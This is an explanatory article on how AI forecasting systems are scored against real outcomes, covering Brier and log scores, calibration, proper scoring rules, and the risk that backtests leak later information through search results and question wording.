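# Testing AI forecasts against outcomes and correcting the models that fail

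## What does it mean to check an AI forecast against the outcome?

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems to estimate how likely future events are, such as a candidate winning an election, a price rising, a storm hitting a particular place or a new policy having a certain effect. Anyone who kept the estimate can later compare it with the outcome. Researchers and companies now do this routinely. They record each probability with its date, score it when the outcome is known, look for the cause of large errors, change the system and test it again on new events. The dated forecasts, outcomes and scores form the system's track record.

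For example, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The system could read only web pages saved in October. It gave a probability of 72% on the first run and 75% on the second.

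The union had begun a two-week warning strike on October 13 and had said that an indefinite strike would follow. Instead, it suspended the warning strike on October 22, and on December 23 it signed an agreement with the government that included a 40% raise. The question therefore resolved No, meaning it was officially settled as No. The exact wording matters here. Nigerian lecturers did stop work for more than a week that October, but the strike didn't count because it began two days before the question's window opened.

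The usual measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The 72% forecast scores 0.52. A stronger system that the same researchers had built gave 30%, which scores 0.09.

The next step is to find the fault. The weaker system had relied mainly on a statement by the union's president that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet later to decide when an indefinite strike should begin. Liptay and colleagues concluded that the system had mistaken a bargaining position for a commitment. The stronger system put more weight on the negotiations, which had made progress on five of seven demands, and on the union's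 habit of giving the government a few weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike.

An obvious correction is to tell the system to discount what leaders threaten and watch what they do. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, includes comments from an entrant in a 2026 tournament for AI systems ("bots"). The entrant gave almost exactly this instruction for political questions and thought it filtered out some noise. The Nigerian question can't show whether the instruction improves forecasts in general, because any rule that lowers the probability of threatened strikes will improve the score on a threatened strike that never came.

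A correction can improve the score on the questions that prompted it but worsen forecasts on new ones. Suppose the system gives each of ten threatened strikes a 72% chance of going ahead, and seven do. Its average Brier score is 0.21. The developer studies the three misses and lowers the forecast for such threats to 40%, which improves the score on those three questions from 0.52 to 0.16. But if seven of the next ten threatened strikes also go ahead, the average score is 0.30, which is worse than before the correction and worse than answering 50% every time.

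The same thing has happened with real corrections. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, had a program search for better instructions using 112 questions, then compared the results with the old instructions on 230 others. Those questions were still open, so he scored the forecasts against the Metaculus crowd's current forecast. By that standard, the instructions tuned for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model beat the old ones. In autumn 2025, both versions were tested on about 350 new questions and scored against the outcomes. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, the tuned version did worse, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the old one. Nobody has established why, but the crowd forecasts may have been out of date, or the earlier questions may have been unlike the later ones.

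Another entrant in the Metaculus tournaments placed 20th in autumn 2025, made several changes that each seemed reasonable, and fell to about 63rd in spring 2026. The entrant made all the changes at once, and the competition had changed too, so it's unclear which of them caused the drop. The entrant concluded that it was better to make one change at a time and measure its effect.

### What an AI forecaster consists of

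Most AI forecasters are built around a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model's training data end at a date called the training cutoff, so by itself it lacks information about recent events that bear on a question about next month. Developers therefore add other software, which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a "scaffold" that takes the model through a long research process. The term "AI forecaster" refers to the model and this software together.

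The bots that Metaculus runs itself are among the simplest of these assemblies. According to Metaculus, each bot does one internet search, gives the results to the model with about 30 lines of instructions, repeats the forecast five times and submits a combination of the five answers. The instructions tell the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before answering, it has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. The instructions also tell it to give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

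More elaborate systems let the model choose its own searches. The ones Liptay and colleagues tested typically looked at 50 to 300 search snippets and read 5 to 20 full pages per question, which took five or six minutes and cost 14 to 55 cents, depending on the model.

The repetition is useful because the same system can give quite different answers to the same question. Liptay and colleagues ran their Opus 4.6 forecaster eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 38% of them some runs gave a probability above 50% and others below. Averaging the runs smooths out this variation. Averaging across different models can also help, without any new insight into the questions. On the 1,367 questions for which all the results were available, the mean of four systems scored 0.125, slightly better than the best single system's 0.130.

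An error can come from any of these parts, and sometimes it has nothing to do with the model's judgment. One entrant in the spring 2026 tournament added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions, so every later forecast that day silently defaulted to 50%. A developer who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the model was underconfident.

A numerical model, such as a weather model, starts from measurements of temperature, pressure and wind and computes later values of the same quantities. It does this many times a day, with a long archive of past cases to learn from or check against. Unlike a numerical model, a language model can read a union's press release. That is its main advantage when signs of change appear in news or official announcements before they appear in any series of numbers. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*,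 a survey of the field, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) find no proof that language models extend numerical series more accurately than specialised models do. They cite one experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. For tomorrow's temperature, a language model may therefore add expense without improving the forecast. The Nigerian strike had no series to extend, but both kinds of forecast are checked against outcomes in the same way.

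Many of the questions come from forecasting platforms, such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, where members of the public enter probabilities and the site combines them into a crowd forecast. Others come from prediction markets, such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. The most demanding human comparison is with superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were close to that level. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals scored better than the ten best bots by a margin that chance could easily explain.

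### Backtests and live tests

A fair test, which statisticians call an out-of-sample test, uses cases that played no part in building or tuning the system. In a backtest, those cases are past events, and the system is meant to use only information available by an earlier date. In a live test, the system makes its forecast before anyone knows the answers.

The Nigerian forecast was a backtest. Liptay and colleagues had stored about 10,100 web pages for each of 1,417 questions asked in October 2025, and they ran their systems on this archive after the questions had resolved. The main advantage of this method is speed. At 55 cents a question, a developer can test a changed system on the whole set for under $800 and compare it with the old version on the same questions and evidence. Nobody can rerun a live forecast this way, because once the outcome is known, the answer is all over the web.

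Backtest scores are harder to trust because information from after the forecast date may reach the system through its training or its searches, a fault known as temporal leakage. A set of past questions also becomes less useful as newer models are trained on later data. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to draw on later knowledge when Liptay and colleagues gave it the October questions. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) add in *ForecastBench* that published training cutoffs are only estimates, and that developers have a financial motive to make their scores on fixed question sets look good. One of the Metaculus entrants says that backtest scores "look far better than live".

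In a live test, the answers don't exist yet, so they can't leak to the model, but the results take longer to arrive. Metaculus describes a 2025 tournament in which a new question opened every two hours and closed before the next one appeared, and the professionals' forecasts stayed hidden so that bots couldn't copy them. The spring 2026 round ran from January 7 to April 15, but Metaculus reports that some of its questions didn't resolve until May. A developer who finds a fault in May has to wait for the next season to learn whether the repair works. For people who want faster feedback, Metaculus' *FutureEval* page lists a smaller tournament every two weeks alongside the main one every four months. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuous live test, ForecastBench, and withholds a new model's score for 50 days because Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language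 models predict the future?* that a reliable estimate takes about that long.

It therefore makes sense to use backtests to choose among possible corrections and live tests to find out whether the chosen one works. Metaculus notes that several systems developed with strict backtests later did well in live tests, but that developers who never backtest have also stayed competitive. The benefit of backtesting is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

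### From rain forecasts to language models

People were checking forecasts against outcomes long before AI. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters tailored their statements to the scoring system their employer used. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed a score for probability forecasts that gives forecasters no reason to report anything but an honest estimate. He also compared 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale of the stated probabilities. The paper does not include a new test of the adjusted forecasts.

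Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied the same discipline to politics, first by collecting dated predictions from experts and later through the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in forecasting tournaments. The term "superforecaster" comes from this work. The project also tested a correction by training a randomly chosen group of forecasters in a set of principles. The training improved accuracy by 6 to 12%, according to figures Liptay and colleagues cite.

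Researchers began testing language models on tournament questions in 2022, and the models did poorly. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting platforms and a news archive sorted by date, so that a model would see only articles from before the outcome. Their best model got 65% of yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd. Two years later, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, found that most models without access to news still did about as well as guessing, or worse. When they added news search, step-by-step reasoning and averaging, the resulting system had a Brier score of 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but the 2026 systems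 have recognisably the same design as the one Halawi and colleagues built.

### Where the method works

Checking forecasts against outcomes can improve a forecaster only if the outcomes arrive soon, there are many of them, they are fairly independent of one another, and future cases resemble past ones.

How quickly questions resolve matters because each round of correction has to wait for the outcomes. In Halawi and colleagues' data, questions took an average of 42 days to resolve, which allows several rounds a year. The time between a forecast and its resolution is called its horizon, and ForecastBench includes horizons from seven days to ten years. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 can't be scored until 2034, when the model that made it will be obsolete.

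Forecasts have to be checked in large numbers because they are probabilities. If a forecaster's 72% is exactly right, the event still fails to happen 28% of the time, so one miss proves very little. Small improvements also take many questions to detect. When Liptay and colleagues replaced one version of Google's Gemini model with the next, the Brier score fell from 0.138 to 0.129 on all 1,417 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.002 to 0.016. With a quarter as many questions, the interval would be about twice as wide and would include zero.

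A large number of questions can also be misleading if the questions are related. ForecastBench takes some questions from databases, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by a given date, and asks each one at eight time horizons. A system that misreads Niger may well be wrong at several of them, and those errors are closer to one mistake than to several independent ones. Metaculus gives related questions in its bot tournament less weight for this reason. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that their error margins assume independent questions and are therefore probably too narrow.

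Whether future cases will resemble past ones is the hardest of the three to verify, because the future cases can't be inspected yet. Zou and colleagues split their questions by date and found that the share on social topics rose from 12.6% in the earlier set to 28.2% in the later one, possibly because of Covid-19. The Nigerian dispute has the same problem on a small scale. The December settlement was the first renegotiated agreement between the union and the government since 2009. The union's next ultimatum will come under new terms, so a rule about how seriously to take its threats could fit every dispute up to 2025 and still fail on the next one.

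## What do accuracy scores and calibration measure?

A developer comparing two versions of an AI forecaster has to summarize hundreds of probabilities and outcomes in a few numbers. The choice of measures matters because a system can improve on one while getting worse on another, and under some measures it scores best by reporting something other than its best estimate.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

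The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of Yes and y is 1 if the outcome is Yes and 0 if it is No. Brier's original formula also added the squared error on No, so the scores in his 1950 paper are twice as large as modern ones.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome: ln p after a Yes and ln(1 − p) after a No. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0, so higher is better. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a wrong forecast is made at 99.9% instead of 99%, its Brier score barely worsens, from 0.980 to 0.998, but its log score drops from −4.6 to −6.9. A wrong forecast at 100% has a log score of minus infinity, which keeps the forecaster's average at minus infinity whatever its later scores. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*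 points out that going from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 if the forecaster is right but loses 2.3 if it is wrong.

Forecasts of prices and temperatures need to cover a range of values. They are usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes this as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, such as whether the temperature will be below 18 degrees, below 18.1 degrees and so on. The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, such as degrees or dollars, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

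These are all proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, such as one equal to the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Metaculus uses the example "Will I roll a 6 on this fair die?" An honest forecast of 17% would score 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% would score 0.80, so the forecaster gains by understating the chance.

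The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the reported probability p, and (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q.

By the same formula, a probability that is off by 10 percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.01, and one that is off by 20 worsens it by 0.04. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which also peaks only at p = q.

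Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%, fails this test. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% will all be right 70% of the time. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because the honest forecast gets the best expected score but many other forecasts get the same score. A developer who selects systems by accuracy won't notice one that gives forecasts of 99% when it should give 70%.

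Accuracy can also make useful forecasts look worthless. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experiment in which 96.6% of his tornado forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Yet tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 warnings (28%) and only 23 of his 2,703 all-clears (under 1%). Using those two percentages as probability forecasts would have given a Brier score of 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 from forecasting the overall rate of 1.8% every time. Both sets of probabilities have the same accuracy, because even 28% is below 50% and so counts as a forecast of "no tornado".

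An honest forecaster can lose a contest even under a strictly proper score. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a hidden coin that sets the chance of every event in a set at either two-thirds or one-third. The honest forecast is 50% for each event, which gives an average log score of −0.69. A forecaster that always says two-thirds averages −0.64 if the chance is two-thirds and −0.87 if it is one-third, so this gamble is worse on average. But if one rival always says two-thirds and another always says one-third, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster on a long list of questions. A presidential election can have the same effect as the coin on a whole year of political questions. Nobody has established that language models gamble like this, but the top system on a leaderboard may owe some of its lead to an assumption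 behind many of its forecasts that happened to come true.

### What goes into a Brier score

The Brier score mixes several things together. In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley dispute, showed how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Computing the parts starts with grouping all forecasts that have the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate, which is the share of all questions that resolved Yes. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

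Take a forecaster with 100 questions:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

- Calibration error: ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02
- Discrimination: ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04
- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The Brier score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Adding up the 100 squared errors directly gives the same figure.

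Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers a more intuitive reading of the parts. Replacing every 80% forecast with 60%, the rate at which those events actually happened, lowers the score from 0.22 to 0.20. This 0.02 reduction is the calibration error. Forecasting the base rate of 40% every time would score 0.24, which is the uncertainty. The corrected forecasts score 0.04 lower than that, and this difference is the discrimination.

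A developer can reduce calibration error by converting the forecast probabilities to different numbers, but a conversion rule based on past outcomes still has to be tested on new questions. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. If a forecaster gave 80% to 30 events that happened and 20 that didn't, no conversion rule can separate the two groups, because all 50 events would get the same new number. Separating them would take better evidence or better reasoning about it.

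### Calibration curves and the trouble with bins

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots observed frequency against stated probability. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. In the 100-question example, the point for the 20% forecasts lies on the diagonal and the point for the 80% forecasts lies 20 percentage points below it. Brier's table of rain forecasts is an early version of this comparison. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time.

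Expected calibration error summarizes the curve in one number. *Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey, defines it as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. For the 100 questions, it is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. Murphy's calibration error for the same forecasts is 0.02 because it squares the gaps.

Few forecasts share exactly the same value, so analysts group them into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and the measured calibration depends on the bins they choose. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on 50 questions, of which 60% resolve Yes, and 60% on another 50, of which 80% resolve Yes. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the expected calibration error is zero even though each group's probability is off by 20 percentage points. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents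 an interactive tool for examining calibration curves, warns that this kind of cancellation is common in practice and that a small change in the number of bins can drastically change the curve.

Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer forecasts in each. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns a 70% probability to each of ten independent events, the share that happen will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average, purely by chance. With 100 events, the average gap is about 4 points. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that the customary 15 bins understated the error in some of its experiments, but that the size of the test set limits how many bins an analyst can use.

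Binning also stops Murphy's three parts from adding up to the Brier score, which itself needs no bins. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The true Brier score was 0.19, but with only a few bins the three parts added up to as much as 25% more. Siegert explains that the calculation in effect replaces each forecast with the average of its bin, so the parts describe a cruder set of forecasts than the forecaster issued. Calibration figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same bins and similar numbers of questions.

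### Calibration without skill

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 100 wins. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster knows more about who might win but is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do.

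The forecast with front-runners is more useful, and its Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. In Murphy's terms, calibration error worsens its score by 0.0005 and discrimination improves it by 0.0019. The calibration error may not reflect a fault. With one winner and five front-runners, the observed frequency in that group can only be 0% or 20%, so a forecast of 10% will look wrong either way. Checking whether 10% was about right would require a series of conclaves.

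Calibration and accuracy scores can also rank real systems differently. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combining forecasts from several language models, reports both measures and cautions that a lower expected calibration error need not mean a lower Brier score. A developer who tuned a system only for calibration could succeed by moving every forecast towards the base rate.

Calibration still matters a great deal to anyone who acts on the forecasts, because they need the stated probabilities to match how often the events happen. Suppose a shipper can reroute a cargo for $70,000 and so avoid a loss of $100,000 if the dockers strike. Rerouting pays only if the chance of a strike is above 70%. If the 50 forecasts of 80% in the earlier example, of which 60% came true, were about dock strikes, the shipper would reroute 50 times and spend $3.5 million to avoid losses of $3 million.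 Had the forecaster said 60%, the shipper would not have rerouted and would have been $500,000 better off.

A shipper who could reroute for $30,000 would have done so at either 60% or 80%, so the miscalibration would have cost nothing. How much an error matters depends on the user's costs. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result, due largely to Mark Schervish, that connects these costs to the choice of score. The Brier score in effect averages over users whose ratios of cost to loss are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The log score gives more weight to the extremes, so a user who would act on a 1% risk counts about 25 times as much as one who would act at 50%. This makes the log score worth reporting for rare disasters, where the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% risk can determine whether preparing is worthwhile.

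### Easy questions, hard questions and wrong answers

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who always forecasts the base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.0475 when 5% do. Lower scores are better, so 0.10 would be very good on the first set but much worse than forecasting the base rate on the second.

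Averaging Brier scores across even-odds and rare-event questions can also give too little credit for predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions averages 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. The log score reduces this imbalance somewhat but doesn't remove it.

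Most questions resolve No. Metaculus reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament did. A bot that answered 33% every time, without reading the questions, would have had a Brier score of 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave older Claude models questions from Polymarket with no web search or other help. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast, set with hindsight to the base rate, scored 0.216, so the models' advantage was only 0.024 to 0.033. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sport. It may have been better at forecasting weather, or the weather questions may have been easier to score well on. If only 15% of them resolved Yes, a constant forecast of 15% would have scored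 0.128, so the raw scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The difference between the 0.179 scored by Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system and the 0.130 scored by the best single system that Liptay and colleagues tested in 2026 is not a sound measure of progress, because the systems answered different questions. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when they cover exactly the same situations. Li and colleagues follow that rule by comparing two models only on the questions that both answered. This isn't always possible on a benchmark that runs for years, so ForecastBench adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions.

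Accuracy scores and calibration are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are correct. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways, and that an automated method of settling questions by web search had an error rate of 1 to 5%. Over 100 questions, a single wrong resolution against a 99% forecast adds about 0.01 to the average Brier score, which is roughly the improvement Liptay and colleagues measured when they replaced one version of Gemini with the next. Comparing two systems on the same questions removes much of this error, but a wrong resolution still gives a larger penalty to the system that was more confident in the correct answer.

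Wrong resolutions also weaken the incentive to be honest, because forecasts are scored against the recorded outcomes. If 5% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, a forecaster that is certain of an event does best by forecasting 95%. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect on the log score for events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 5% errors, a forecaster that knew those probabilities perfectly could hide some of what it knew by never forecasting below 9% or above 91%, and this would improve its score, though only by about 0.005.

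Organisers can reduce the problem by removing doubtful questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament, at least one because it was too ambiguous to resolve clearly.

### Scores relative to a market or to other forecasters

A relative score compares a forecaster with a reference on the same questions. The simplest is the skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that score the same as the reference and negative for worse ones. In the 100-question example, with the base rate as the reference, it is 1 − 0.22/0.24, or about 8%. Because of the division, skill scores are generally not proper, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, but Murphy showed that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

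A forecast looks more skillful when it is compared with a weak reference. Siegert looked at 27 years of seasonal forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had an average error of 0.138 degrees on the continuous ranked probability score. The long-run distribution of temperatures scored 0.22. A simple rule based on the previous summer did better, scoring 0.18, because summers were getting warmer. Using that rule as the reference instead of the long-run distribution cut the forecasts' apparent advantage roughly in half.

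For political and economic events, a market price is often the hardest forecast to beat. An AI forecaster that finds the price online and copies it will get a good Brier score but add no new information. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that ambitious benchmarks measure how much a system improves on the human crowd's forecast. Under that measure, the system may as well see the crowd's forecast, since copying it would show no improvement.

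*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, does this by subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. The uncertainty cancels out because both are scored on the same questions. If the market is well calibrated, the difference is the forecaster's extra discrimination minus its own calibration error. *Foresight Arena* estimates the achievable gain over a busy market at only about 0.01 to 0.03. A calibration error of 0.02, as in the 100-question example, could erase most or all of that gain, so a forecaster might have better information than the market and still fail to beat it.

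Metaculus builds its relative scores on the log score. Its head-to-head score for two forecasters is

100 × ln(p1/p2),

where p1 and p2 are the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. On the Nigerian strike question, which resolved No, one system gave the strike 72% and the other 30%. They had therefore given 28% and 70% to No, and the weaker system's head-to-head score would be 100 × ln(0.28/0.70), or −92. Smaller differences are easier to read: 10 points is roughly the gap between 55% and 50% on something that happened.

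A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average of their head-to-head scores against every other forecaster. If three forecasters gave 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happened, their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. An unpredictable event lowers everyone's log score, but comparing forecasters with each other cancels much of that effect. Metaculus keeps scores finite by limiting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible peer score on such a question is −691.

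An ordinary peer score on Metaculus averages over the whole time a question is open, which forecasters could exploit. For example, the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. A forecaster could say nearly 100% at first, collect a high score if a landing came early, and lower the forecast to their real estimate later. Metaculus prevents this by giving a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. In the bot tournaments it uses a "spot" peer score, which counts only the forecast in place when the question closes.

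The tournament ranking adds up these scores, so answering more questions helps any bot with a positive average. In spring 2026, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points per question and finished fifth, behind a bot that averaged 16.0 but answered more questions.

A peer score also depends on who the peers are. Metaculus cautions that a good score among bots doesn't mean the same as a good score among the people on its main site. If the other entrants improve, an unchanged bot's score falls. The entrant who dropped from 20th to about 63rd between two seasons could have run the old bot alongside the new one on the same questions to separate the effect of changing the bot from the effect of stronger competition.

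## Can an AI forecaster be tested on events that have already happened?

Backtests are quick, but information from after the forecast date can leak in through a system's searches or its training data. Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can also give away answers, even to a system with no such information.

### Leaks in the questions

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a developer building a backtest from resolved questions in 2025 can include this one, with the answer No. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce the answer without forecasting. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been resolved by 2025 if the answer was No.

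The same reasoning can reveal that the answer is Yes. The questions that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024 had all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and one of them asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset, PROPHET, was trivial to answer for the same reason. If a system whose Brier score otherwise averages 0.18 got all of these questions exactly right, its score would improve by about 0.007 on the first dataset and 0.018 on the second. Nobody has shown that the tested systems exploited this.

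The remedy is to include a question only if somebody could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. This removes most questions with distant deadlines, so a backtest overrepresents short-term questions.

Questions that a program writes afterwards from news reports have a different fault, which is that they can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in the Daily Oracle dataset is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call the judgement subjective.

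One test measured how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers. A small language model from 2021, trained on some of the questions, answered later ones without any news articles. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model can't have known about events in 2024, so it must have picked up patterns in the wording. The same method got only 55% right on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site.

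Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe a backtest built from calendars of scheduled events. For a forecast date of July 1, 2026, their program looked up statistics, company earnings and central bank decisions that were due later, and turned each into a question by a fixed rule. One question asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first reported for the first quarter. The statistics office released the figure on August 13. Because the rule uses only earlier values, the outcome can't influence the threshold. One-off events such as elections and product launches are harder to turn into questions this way, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their 287 questions were written when the outcomes were already visible.

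### Leaks through search

Many backtests let the system search the web but ask the search engine for pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limited their searches to dates before each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model graded the pages, and its grades exactly matched those of human graders on 76% of a sample of 134.

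Some pages had changed since they first appeared. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to a story about a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by leaving something out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which indicates that there had not been one by 2024.

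These leaks can make a mediocre forecaster look excellent. El Lahib and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no web pages, hardly better than answering 50% every time. The score was 0.242 with an average of 74 clean pages per question, and 0.108 with about five pages that contained major leaks. The researchers picked questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, so the average effect on a whole backtest would be smaller.

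Search rankings can reveal later events even after every page with later information is removed, because search engines rank old pages using what people have cared about since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, a year before anyone had heard of Covid-19, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article may well have been old, but a reader could infer from its high ranking that something would happen to the Electoral College on January 6.

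The strictest defence is to search a frozen collection of documents. Liptay and colleagues searched pages they had saved in October 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, the search tool for that archive takes its ranking from a live Google search and then drops pages that aren't in the archive, so the ranking can still leak later information. Wang and colleagues' own archive contains about 20 million news pages that a crawler had saved before July 1, 2026, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. Their search tool ranks documents using only word statistics from the archive.

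The date a crawler saved a page is more reliable than the date the page displays. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system for training forecasters, dates the articles in its archive mainly by the publication or modification dates supplied with them, and uses the crawl date only when those are missing. More of the archive becomes searchable as the simulated date advances, so a system can revise its forecast as news comes in. An article with the wrong date could still become searchable too early.

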